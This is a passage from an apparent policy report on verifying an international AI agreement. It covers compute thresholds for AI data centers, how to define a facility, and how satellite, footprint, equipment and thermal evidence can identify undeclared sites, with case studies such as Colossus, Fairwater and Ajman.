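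Nvidia's H200 shows the difference. It has the same 16-bit speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory, according to Nvidia's specifications. Sixteen H200s provide about 15,832 TFLOP/s, just within the compute limit, but their 2,256 GB of memory is far above the new memory limit. Ten H200s, with 1,410 GB, are enough to meet the definition, but nine, with 1,269 GB, are not.

The sixteen H200s narrowly stay within the compute limit because the H100's speed is rounded up from 989.5 to 990 TFLOP/s. If it were rounded down to 989, the limit would be 15,824 TFLOP/s and they would exceed it. Agreeing on a rating for each chip model would settle this before anyone inspected a site.

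MIRI based the revision on a simulation and claimed that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The full report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), came out later, on May 28, and gave a smaller figure for cost. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost by roughly 50 percent and again require about five times as many sites. The largest model that fits at one unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to about 91 billion.

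These estimates are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more. Even if the numbers are right, the limit does not close the loophole, although MIRI's post claims it does. Rahman concludes only that the limit makes evasion expensive and complicated, which leaves more for other methods, such as chip registries and whistleblowers, to detect.

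The revision also leaves unclear which memory counts. The new definition refers to "accelerator memory", but MIRI explains it as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, a faster and more expensive type. Rahman, too, assumes that film studios' rendering computers are exempt because they use a different type. Fifty-four graphics cards with 24 GB each would have 1,296 GB in total, which is over the limit if all accelerator memory counts but not if only high-bandwidth memory does.

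As chips improve, owners will be able to keep fewer of them unregistered. According to Rahman's figures, each GPU in the GB200 rack has 192 GB of memory and more than twice the speed of an H100. Seven would exceed the memory limit, and eight would exceed both limits. A single server may therefore exceed a limit that was set at two servers of the previous generation.

### What governments have written

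The closest official precedent is US Executive Order 14110, which was in effect from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. Rahman, treating the order together with the Commerce Department's proposed rule for implementing it, summarizes the reporting threshold as a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with links above 300 Gbit/s. The compute threshold is about 6,300 times MIRI's limit. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s if operations are counted in 16-bit format but only about 51,000 in 8-bit format, so the choice of format alone could exempt a cluster worth more than a billion dollars.

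Other laws set thresholds for models instead of facilities, so they are of little use for classifying a building. The EU's AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 sets a threshold for data centers in electrical power, requiring those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report on their energy performance. Fewer than five of the Nvidia racks described earlier would reach this level, but so would a hall of ordinary servers, because the threshold does not depend on the type of chip.

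Several American proposals from 2026 also define data centers by power. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would make large computing loads pay more of the costs they impose on the grid. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the bill sets no minimum size for a "computational load site" but defines a "covered load" as a demand of 20 megawatts or more from data centers at one site or at several under common ownership or control. The Senate had passed the bill 62 to 33 and it still had to go to the House, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

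Another bill comes closer to defining an AI data center. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in the House on June 8, would require annual environmental reports from any facility, or connected group of facilities, that exceeds 50 megawatts and houses equipment for AI training, inference or deployment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that the House sent the bill to two committees and that a Senate version followed a day later. It also describes the Ratepayer Protection Act, which has a 100-megawatt threshold and passed the House 417 to 3 in September but stalled in the Senate.

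None of these bills would limit AI, and their definitions would need changes before an AI agreement could use them. On a literal reading, the environmental bill would apply to an entire 60-megawatt data center with only one rack of AI chips, because the data center "houses" AI equipment. The grid bill's covered load excludes computing equipment that is ancillary to another business. That exclusion makes sense for electricity charges, but in an AI agreement it could exempt a large cluster inside a steelworks.

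### What counts as one facility

A threshold also needs a unit, such as a building or a campus. Epoch AI's sources put each building on the Abilene campus at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. No building there would reach a threshold of 200 megawatts per building, although the developer planned 1.2 gigawatts for the campus. If the threshold applied to the whole campus, two buildings would be enough to reach it. A per-building threshold would also encourage developers to put up more and smaller buildings.

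The chip cluster is the unit most closely tied to function, because an AI agreement concerns chips that can work together on one computation. But a crew can join two clusters or split one by changing cables, and nobody outside would notice. A data hall is easier to define because it has walls, and using it as the unit allows for buildings that are only partly used for AI. However, data halls are not much help to an image analyst, who sees only the roof over all of them.

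Buildings and campuses are both visible. Verifiers from rival states would usually draw the same outline around a building, but the boundary of a campus is less clear. When Epoch AI looked for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, it also found Amazon and Microsoft sites there. A boundary around the business park would combine the sites of three competing companies, while a boundary around one fenced site would include only part of Prometheus.

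Distance is not a reliable boundary either. Sevilla and Troynikov, in a 2025 study cited by Rahman, judged it technically feasible to link large data centers for a single training run. Their example had 23 of them, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. If each campus counted separately, the agreement might treat this system as 23 medium-sized computers, even if it were the largest computer in the world. The grid bill adds up sites with a common owner, but a company may own sites that never work together, or rent chips from several owners and use them as one computer.

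Shared buildings cause a similar problem at a smaller scale. Suppose three companies each keep one eight-chip H100 server in the same commercial data center. The 24 chips are physically co-located, so they form a covered chip cluster under MIRI's definition, even if no cable connects them and no tenant has more than eight. This is arguably the right result, since connecting them would take very little work. But the definition does not determine who has to declare them. The building's operator is the obvious choice, because it knows who rents each hall and how much power each tenant uses, though it may not know which chips the tenants have installed. The operator could declare the building and require each tenant to supply an inventory.

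Scher and colleagues propose that parties reduce such cases by avoiding keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. They concede that mixed data centers are common today and that separating the equipment may be more trouble than monitoring it in place.

A definition has to specify when a campus built in phases starts to count. Under MIRI's definition, an empty building has no capacity, so a campus enters the category when enough chips arrive. Parties would also have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips. Under the grid bill, a project counts from the start if it can reasonably be expected to reach 20 megawatts when complete. This gives earlier warning but depends on plans, which change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Crusoe cut back its Goodnight campus.

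It would probably be best to use different units for different duties. When construction begins, owners would declare the whole site, since that is the unit a verifier can find. The category would depend on the chips present, which the owner would list by hall so that inspectors could check one hall without entering the others.

### A sample definition

The following definition is illustrative. Its lower limits come from MIRI. Its upper limit, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is roughly the size of the smallest data center that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate.

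A site is the land and buildings that share a substation, power plant or cooling plant, regardless of who owns or rents them. Its capacity is the total 16-bit speed, without sparsity, of all AI chips present, whether or not they are running. An agreed list gives the speed of each chip model. Chips at different sites count together if the links between the sites exceed a data rate set in an annex. That rate would have to be well above 25 Gbit/s, because cloud companies already connect ordinary data centers at higher rates.

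1. A large AI compute facility is a site with a capacity of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.
2. A small AI compute facility is any other site with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory attached to its AI chips.
3. An uncovered site is one that exceeds neither of the lower limits.

If the evidence fits more than one of these categories, the verifier records the site as undetermined and states what further evidence would decide between them. The verifier may also request an inspection.

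The weather service's building, with 14,400 GPUs in 200 racks, has a capacity of nearly 33,000 H100-equivalents, so it is a large AI compute facility. A verifier who knew only its power draw would have to record the building as undetermined until inspectors counted the racks.

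## Searching for sites by land cover and building footprint

Inspectors can count racks only in a building the verifier already knows about. If the owner has not declared a building, the verifier has to find it among all the other large buildings in the country. The search usually starts with satellite images, because construction changes the ground in ways that are easy to see from above.

### What repeated images show

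On an empty site, builders clear and level the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof. Most cooling and electrical equipment arrives later. Change detection means comparing images of the same place from different dates to find where the surface has changed. Where plants cover the ground, software can use a vegetation index called NDVI, calculated from the red and near-infrared light that the ground reflects:

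NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so a green field has a high vegetation index, while bare soil and roofs have much lower ones. A large, lasting drop suggests that someone has cleared the land. Harvests also lower the index, so the two images should come from the same season. Janosov controlled for season in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, which measured the change at 42 sites and recorded the land cover each one replaced. The index is less useful in a desert, where there is little vegetation to lose.

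Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters, so a building with a footprint of 100,000 square meters fills about 1,000 pixels, and an analyst can follow its construction from land clearing to foundations to roof. A building with a footprint of 2,000 square meters fills only 20 pixels and looks like a small pale patch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container, which would cover less than a third of one pixel.

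Commercial images can have pixels of 50 centimeters or less, so at least 400 fit in one Sentinel-2 pixel. At that resolution an analyst can tell a road from a trench and see loading docks or rows of machinery. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, covering a country of one million square kilometers once would cost about $15 million, so it makes sense to search widely with the free images and buy sharper ones only where something has changed. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) is a webinar open to the press, which suggests that this kind of work is no longer limited to intelligence agencies.

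Epoch AI used both kinds of image to find an Amazon data center in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers had read in a news report that Amazon had sites in the county. They looked over a large part of it, noticed a broad area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in on the buildings there. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Besides the images, they needed the news report to narrow the search to one county and a known Amazon site for comparison.

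Change detection can miss a reused building, such as the former appliance factory in Memphis where xAI installed Colossus. A search limited to newly built land would have missed the site unless it also detected the equipment that xAI added outside.

### Why land-cover maps stop at "built-up"

A verifier could also start from a ready-made land-cover map. To produce one, analysts usually label sample places as water, forest, buildings and so on. Software uses these samples to model how each class reflects light, then assigns every pixel in the image to a class. In *Sensing the Cloud*, McCrea (2021) classified images of Northern Virginia from 2015, 2017 and 2019 this way and examined how the land around the region's large cluster of data centers had changed. The data centers' locations came from other data, so McCrea did not need the classification to find them.

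Land cover maps use broad classes. The US National Land Cover Database divides developed land mainly by how much of it is covered by hard surfaces, such as roofs and pavement, and its most intensive class starts at 80 percent coverage. A data center and a warehouse with identical roofs and parking lots both belong in that class. A map with a separate class for industrial and commercial land would also group them together. Sharper images of the roofs would not help much in telling them apart, since builders use the same membranes, metal and concrete for both.

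Land-cover maps can still narrow the search by excluding forests, lakes and farmland. Older maps also help to separate new construction from existing buildings by showing what was on a site before. After these steps, the verifier will have a long list of large buildings.

### The Ajman data center

The FAS study tested what free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth add to a company's own account of a project. It compared the images with announcements by Khazna Data Centers about a data center it built in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced a footprint of 100,000 square meters and 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each, or 100 megawatts in total.

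| Date of image | What the image shows | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units | Nothing yet about this location |
| October 14, 2024 | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground | October 15: work has begun, with operation due by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | The dark line is an unfinished paved road | |
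| April 3, 2025 | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east | April 21: steel structures complete, with the initial phase due in December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, going down over a dark base layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | A metal framework close to completion, except at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 | A roof well under way | |

In the October 2024 image, which had 10-meter pixels, the analyst could tell that someone had disturbed the ground along a line, but needed a sharper image from November to tell that the line was a road. The coarse image was still enough to support Khazna's statement that work had begun.

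Khazna's statement about the steel does not fit the images. The April image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so the steel could have been finished in between, but the May and June images largely rule this out because they show workers still covering the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If the phrase refers to the visible metal framework, the announcement was about four months early.

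The original schedule was also too optimistic. The FAS study puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, but Khazna had promised to complete the project within 15. The roof was still unfinished in November 2025, after the planned start of operations. By then Khazna had already postponed the initial phase to December 2026, a date the study describes as much more realistic.

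None of this shows what the building will contain. The figures of 20 halls and 5 megawatts per hall come from Khazna, and images of the roof cannot confirm them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the UAE, but the images could not show whether any of those chips were going to Ajman. The study suggests that images of open foundations might show where the rows of racks will stand, which would allow a rough estimate of capacity. An analyst who knew the number of rack positions would still not know what the owner had installed in them.

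The study also started from a known location. In May 2024 the site consisted of two yards and some storage units between a power station and a growing housing development. Without Khazna's later announcement, a searcher would have had little reason to connect it with a data center. FAS concludes that satellite imagery of this kind is good for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Large data centers may look too generic, smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and a finished site changes little from month to month.

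Researchers who need a list of data centers seem to start from existing records and use imagery to check them. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) counted 2,132 in the contiguous United States from public information and a commercial database, and used satellite imagery only to validate the list. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) checked vendors' records against aerial images and mapped building footprints. It warns that an address may belong to another building on the same campus and that the images may be out of date.

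Epoch AI has probably gone further than any other public project in finding these sites. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the missing capacity is due to the project's focus on large, recent sites and on the United States, rather than to the limits of imagery. But a verifier searching for undeclared facilities would mainly need to find sites that are absent from news reports and vendors' lists.

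### Detection by software

If software could examine every large building in a country, the search would depend less on such leads. FAS describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual" at present, because it would need a lot of training imagery and data centers are hard to tell from other industrial sites. Some early results exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten report on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). They conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis. They give no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many warehouses the classifier would also flag in a whole country. They may be more optimistic than FAS because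 recognizing large data centers in a sample is easier than finding them among all of a country's other buildings.

The 10-megawatt limit also won't always correspond to 10,000 H100-equivalents, the upper threshold in the sample definition above, because Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion assumes actual H100s. The Nvidia racks in the weather service's building each provide the computing power of about 165 H100s, so 61 of them would reach the threshold while drawing a little over 6 megawatts before cooling. A facility could therefore count as large under the agreement and still be in the power range where Clymer's classifier failed.

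*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) is a global benchmark for classifying critical infrastructure, with data centers as one of its classes. It tests foundation models, which are large models that have already learned general patterns from many images, by training a simple classifier on their output. The scores combine two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real sites that the detector finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

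F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. For data centers, the best model in the benchmark scored 0.514 and the worst 0.334, while a baseline using random features scored 0.291. The best model did about as well as a detector that found half the data centers and half of whose detections were correct, which would score 0.5. When the classifiers had only 30 percent of the training data, the best score fell to 0.479. Electrical substations, which analysts use as a clue to data centers, were even harder to detect, with a best score of 0.195.

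A verifier would also need a detector that works in countries with few confirmed examples to train on. Roofs, building styles and equipment differ between countries, so a detector trained in Virginia may perform worse in Inner Mongolia. Evidence on this is easier to find for other kinds of site. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) tested a detector for methane-related sites in parts of France excluded from its training data. Recall fell, but 70 percent of the detections were correct, and 35 of the correct ones were missing from the reference database. That result is useful for a search, but the test was mild because the new areas were in the same country.

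### Why rare sites produce so many false alarms

Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, and 200 of them are data centers covered by the agreement. A detector catches 95 percent of those data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. These numbers are illustrative, and the detector is probably better than any that exists.

The detector would correctly flag 190 of the 200 data centers, but it would also flag 1 percent of the other 99,800 buildings, which is 998 false alarms. Only 16 percent of the 1,188 alarms would be right, even though the detector makes few mistakes per building, because there are 499 other buildings for every data center.

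Tests with equal numbers of targets and other images hide this problem. *From YOLO to VLMs* (2025), a study of detecting wastewater treatment plants in the Middle East and North Africa, used 1,207 images with a plant and 1,207 without. On that set, the imaginary detector would produce about 1,147 correct alarms and 12 false ones, so 99 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 16 percent in the national search. Anyone offering a detector to a verifier should therefore report its false alarm rate on ordinary buildings, using a sample large enough to measure a rate well below 1 percent.

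Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave about 100 false alarms, and 66 percent of alarms would be right. Adding a second test could also help. If it had the first test's original error rates and made unrelated mistakes, about 180 data centers and 10 other buildings would pass both tests, so 95 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a cold store with a large flat roof and rows of cooling units might pass both tests. Each extra test also misses some real data centers.

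How much the false alarms matter depends on how the flagged buildings are checked. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on a sharp image of each one, all 1,188 would take about 300 hours, which is little time for a national search. Sending inspectors to all of them would mean nearly a thousand visits to warehouses and factories, and the host state would have good reason to refuse. A software alarm should therefore lead to a closer look at the images, but should not by itself justify an inspection.

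The ten data centers that the detector missed are a more serious problem, because they would not be on the list and nobody would review them. The verifier might not even know that there were ten, since the true number of data centers is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

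### Footprint and capacity

Footprint is a poor basis for ranking the buildings on the verifier's list by computing capacity, though it is easy to measure and hard to change. The same floor space can draw about ten times as much power with AI racks as with ordinary servers. An owner may also fill a building slowly. If Khazna equipped only five of the 20 halls at its Ajman site, the site would have a quarter of its announced capacity with the same footprint.

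Footprint also understates the floor area of a multi-story building, because the roof shows the area of only one floor. The Lakeside Technology Center in Chicago, a large data center in a former printing plant, has several floors, so its footprint is a fraction of its floor area. Part of a reused building may also house unrelated tenants or still serve its old purpose.

The table gives power per unit area for three sites and for the compact 10-megawatt facility that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, again drawing on Clymer. One kilowatt per square meter is 0.001 megawatts per square meter.

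| Site | Area | Power | Kilowatts per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene campus, as planned | 3,500,000 m² of land | 1,200 MW | 0.34 |
| Ajman, as announced | 100,000 m² footprint | 100 MW | 1 |
| Compact facility | About 2,000 m² | 10 MW | 5 |
| Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa | About 10,700 m² | 407 MW | 38 |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest, but much of the difference comes from what each figure covers. The Abilene area includes roads and open ground. The Council Bluffs power and area figures, both from McCrea's thesis, probably do not describe the same thing. At the 10 kilowatts per rack typical of ordinary data centers, racks covering the entire floor would draw only about 20 kilowatts per square meter. The 407 megawatts may well be for a whole campus and the area for one building.

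Using published databases can lead to the same mistake. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart. Dividing the power of such a group by the footprint of its most prominent building would greatly exaggerate its power density. The parties should measure power and area within the same boundary, such as the site in the sample definition.

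Even an accurate power figure would not establish a site's computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site had 237 megawatts of IT power (the power for computing equipment alone) and 199,000 H100-equivalents as of September 2026. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, or about 1.7 times the power and 4.5 times the computing capacity.

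Footprint can still set rough bounds on power. The weather service's 20 megawatts would need a building of about 20,000 square meters at the density announced for Ajman, but only 4,000 at the compact facility's density. So a verifier who finds a single-story building of 4,000 square meters might provisionally assume between 4 and 20 megawatts if it is a data center. This range is too wide to decide a category, and a building full of the newest racks could exceed it, but it helps the verifier choose which sites to examine first.

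Verifiers can also use footprint to check declarations. If a party declares a 2-megawatt data center and the images show a new building of 20,000 square meters, the verifier has reason to ask whether the owner plans to add equipment or uses the rest of the space for something else. New roofs at a declared site would raise a similar question. Analysts have to look at the machinery around an unexplained building to find out whether it is a data center.

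## Identifying a data center by its cooling and electrical equipment

Much of the machinery that powers and cools a large data center stands outdoors. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Many other sites have one or two of these, so no single feature is enough.

### The three features from above

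A data hall's roof looks much like a warehouse's, so an analyst has to look at the equipment around it. The Federation of American Scientists bases its descriptions of this equipment mainly on American sites and treats them as guidelines, because designs vary between companies and countries. Most of the equipment is recognizable in images with 50-centimeter pixels. The table also includes gas turbines, which some data centers use as their main power supply.

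| Equipment | Appearance from above | What else could look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | A block with a few large, round fan openings, usually in a cluster | Cooling towers at factories and large offices; dry coolers with large fans |
| Air-cooled chiller | A long box with many small fans in a grid | Chillers at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| Backup generator | A narrow box without fans, in a row beside the building | Shipping containers; generators at hospitals |
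| Substation | A gray concrete yard with steel frames, transformers and metal bars | A substation that serves the neighbors or a factory |
| Gas turbine | A larger unit with a round exhaust stack and square air filters | Turbines at an ordinary power station |

Cooling equipment is the most informative of Epoch AI's three features, because its amount depends on how much heat the building produces. The fans on cooling towers are distinct in ordinary high-resolution images, but those on air-cooled chillers are clear only at a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better. In an image of the Abilene campus, Epoch AI identified a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each as air-cooled chillers. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so the cooling towers are the visible part of the system.

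The equipment is more unusual at a small building than at a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Arrays of cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so an array beside a building of 2,000 square meters is a strong clue that something inside produces a lot of heat.

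Cooling equipment is less distinctive at smaller data centers. At about one megawatt, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 kilowatts, it needs only outdoor units like those of packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of US commercial buildings have.

Backup generators usually stand in evenly spaced rows along the building's walls, and they can be told apart from chillers because they lack fans. In the United States they normally require an air quality permit, which can list their number and capacity, so an analyst can check a count against the permit. A large facility may still have few generators. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

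A substation converts the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Epoch AI expects almost every data center to have one nearby eventually, even if the site first runs on its own power plant. American substations are mostly open yards, but in China a rectangular building often covers the equipment, leaving only the cables outside. FAS reports that substations may also be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, to control their temperature. An analyst used to American examples could mistake an indoor substation for a warehouse and conclude that the site has no substation. Underground cables also make it hard to tell which of several neighboring buildings a substation serves.

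A hospital campus or a semiconductor plant can have all three features. An analyst therefore also has to judge whether the amount of equipment is unusually large for the size of the building and whether there are signs of another use that would explain it, such as an ambulance entrance.

### Colossus in Memphis

FAS applied this approach to an October 19, 2025 satellite image of Colossus 1, the data center that xAI (now SpaceXAI) set up in a former factory in Memphis. The analyst labeled the equipment already knowing what the site was, so the exercise did not test whether these features would reveal an unknown data center.

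The main building has a flat white roof and is much larger than anything around it. FAS concedes that the building might not be identifiable as a data center without the equipment nearby.

The analyst found three substations. In July 2024 the local utility had published an annotated satellite image that listed one at 8 megawatts and another, which was still planned, at 150 megawatts. The third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt substation, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. This matched the utility's May 2025 announcement that it was building a substation to supply xAI with another 150 megawatts. The inference would have been much weaker without the utility's figure for a similar substation on the same site.

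A finished substation may not be supplying any power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site's third substation looked complete in September 2025 but did not appear to be connected to the building. An image from February 2026 shows red cables connecting the two.

FAS found both kinds of cooling equipment in the October image: towers with a few large fans, and rows of smaller air-cooled chillers. According to Epoch AI's timeline, xAI was already removing chillers and adding towers in September, and by February 11, 2026 all the chillers had been removed or disconnected. Accurate descriptions of the site from October and February would differ, so verifiers who compare their findings should date every observation.

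The gas turbines caused a public dispute. Photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 of them in the spring of 2025. FAS says regulators offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and it calls the larger number a clear violation.

Wittenberg (2025) reported at the time, in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, that xAI first applied for permits about six months after the turbines began running and had none until July 2, 2025, when the county health department approved 15 turbines. By this account, xAI had no permit for any of the 35 turbines before that date, rather than a permit for 15 that it exceeded.

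Whether xAI needed a permit was disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that officials relied on an exemption for up to 364 days, and that a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the NAACP civil rights organization, said no such exemption existed for turbines. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later supported the campaigners' reading in a revised turbine rule, which its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) dates to January 15, 2026. As quoted by the NAACP, the rule states that EPA has historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, and the NAACP takes this to mean that xAI's turbines needed permits. The law may still change, as Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that EPA has yet to define a new class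 of "mobile source turbine".

The parties to an AI agreement could also agree that there were 35 turbines and still disagree about whether the owner had broken a rule, if the rule did not make clear which turbines it covered. FAS counted only 12 in the October image, within the permit's limit of 15. But the permit also covers emission controls, according to the Tri-State Defender, and a count cannot establish whether those are working.

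Power plants can also be some distance from the data center they supply. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes another SpaceXAI site in Memphis whose gas turbines are across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there. An analyst who looked only immediately around the building could miss them.

### Amazon and Fairwater

Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, so they lack the most informative of the three features. Yet one of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Epoch AI excludes these buildings from its cooling model because their cooling is hard to analyze from above. It expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, but that would not help a verifier identify existing buildings.

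A search that required visible fans would miss data centers without them. These sites have other recognizable features, such as the rows of backup generators that FAS points out at Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, so the verifier could treat cooling equipment as strong evidence without requiring it. That would produce more false alarms, because many factories also have generators and a substation. Epoch AI avoided this problem in Mississippi by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site, but this worked only because Amazon repeats its designs. The same method would not have identified a converted factory like Colossus.

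Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which appeared as rows of large fans, for cooling towers. It therefore calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size.

The mistake is understandable because Fairwater's fans are about the same size as those on some cooling towers. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, which cool large metal fins connected to a sealed loop of liquid. The cooling towers on a Google building in Omaha have fans 5.5 meters across. But a cooling tower evaporates water, which removes much more heat than blowing air over dry metal, so a model based on towers gives far too high a figure for dry equipment with the same fans. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*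 now estimates 369 megawatts of IT power at the site, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

The error did not affect the conclusion that Fairwater was a data center. But if an agreement had stricter rules for sites above one gigawatt, the error would have put Fairwater in the wrong category. Epoch AI noticed it because the result was implausible for the building. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed, so verifiers should record how they identified the type of cooling as well as how many fans they counted.

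### What thermal images add

Ordinary satellite images record reflected sunlight, so an idle chiller may look the same as a working one. Thermal infrared sensors record radiation that varies with a surface's temperature, and also work at night. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because computing hardware produces so much heat.

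According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images from Memphis in April 2025 that showed more than 30 of the turbines operating. An ordinary photograph could have shown only that the turbines were there.

HotSat-2, which the London company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, may now take the sharpest thermal images of any commercial satellite. Its pixels are as small as 3.5 meters across. A Fairwater fan would be less than two pixels wide, so an analyst might see that a bank of fans was warm but probably could not tell which fans were working. FAS expects images at this resolution to show useful signs from buildings and other infrastructure, but it lists thermal imagery as a subject for future research.

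SatVu makes stronger claims. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), published before the launch, tells investors that the company can detect when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement, but gives no dated case. SatVu also claims that its imaging works "regardless of weather", which is hard to accept because clouds block thermal infrared. Its example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, taken by the company's first satellite before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The image may well show which equipment was running, but it does not show that SatVu can tell an AI data center from a bitcoin mine.

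Independent tests of HotSat-2's images at data centers are hard to find. The closest available evidence comes from a drone, which flies much lower than the satellite and can pick out individual parts of the cooling equipment. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) describes a flight over Fairwater on August 20, 2026. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and benefits if the method looks useful, but its report includes a case where the method did not work.

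Microsoft had announced in June that its first Fairwater facility was fully operational, but an industry database still listed both of its halls as under construction. At one hall, the drone's camera showed warm sections in the large cooling array, with the metal coils warmer than the fans. SynMax concluded that the hall was running at partial or increasing load. The other hall gave no strong signal, because its cooling units are on the sides of the building and have no large surface facing upward. SynMax accepted Microsoft's statement that this hall was also operating. A warm cooling array is therefore good evidence that a hall is running, but a hall that doesn't show one may still be running, so its absence is only weak evidence that the hall is idle.

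The timing of the flight also reduced the contrast between working machinery and its surroundings. The drone flew over the array near midday in clear weather, when the sun had warmed the roofs, concrete and idle equipment. A night flight would avoid much of this problem. SynMax based its conclusion on differences that the sun would not produce, such as warm pipes and variation between sections of the same array.

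Thermal images still would not show what the computers are doing, and even a complete change of user may leave no visible sign. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, yet the only major change Epoch AI saw between its February and June images was the addition of solar panels beside the facility.

### Telling AI data centers from other facilities

An analyst who can see enough of a large site's external equipment can often establish that it is a data center. The presence of this equipment does not show that the site is used for AI, because conventional cloud sites also have cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart judged that satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. They cited an estimate that more than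 80 percent of data centers' power consumption was unrelated to AI. That share has probably fallen since.

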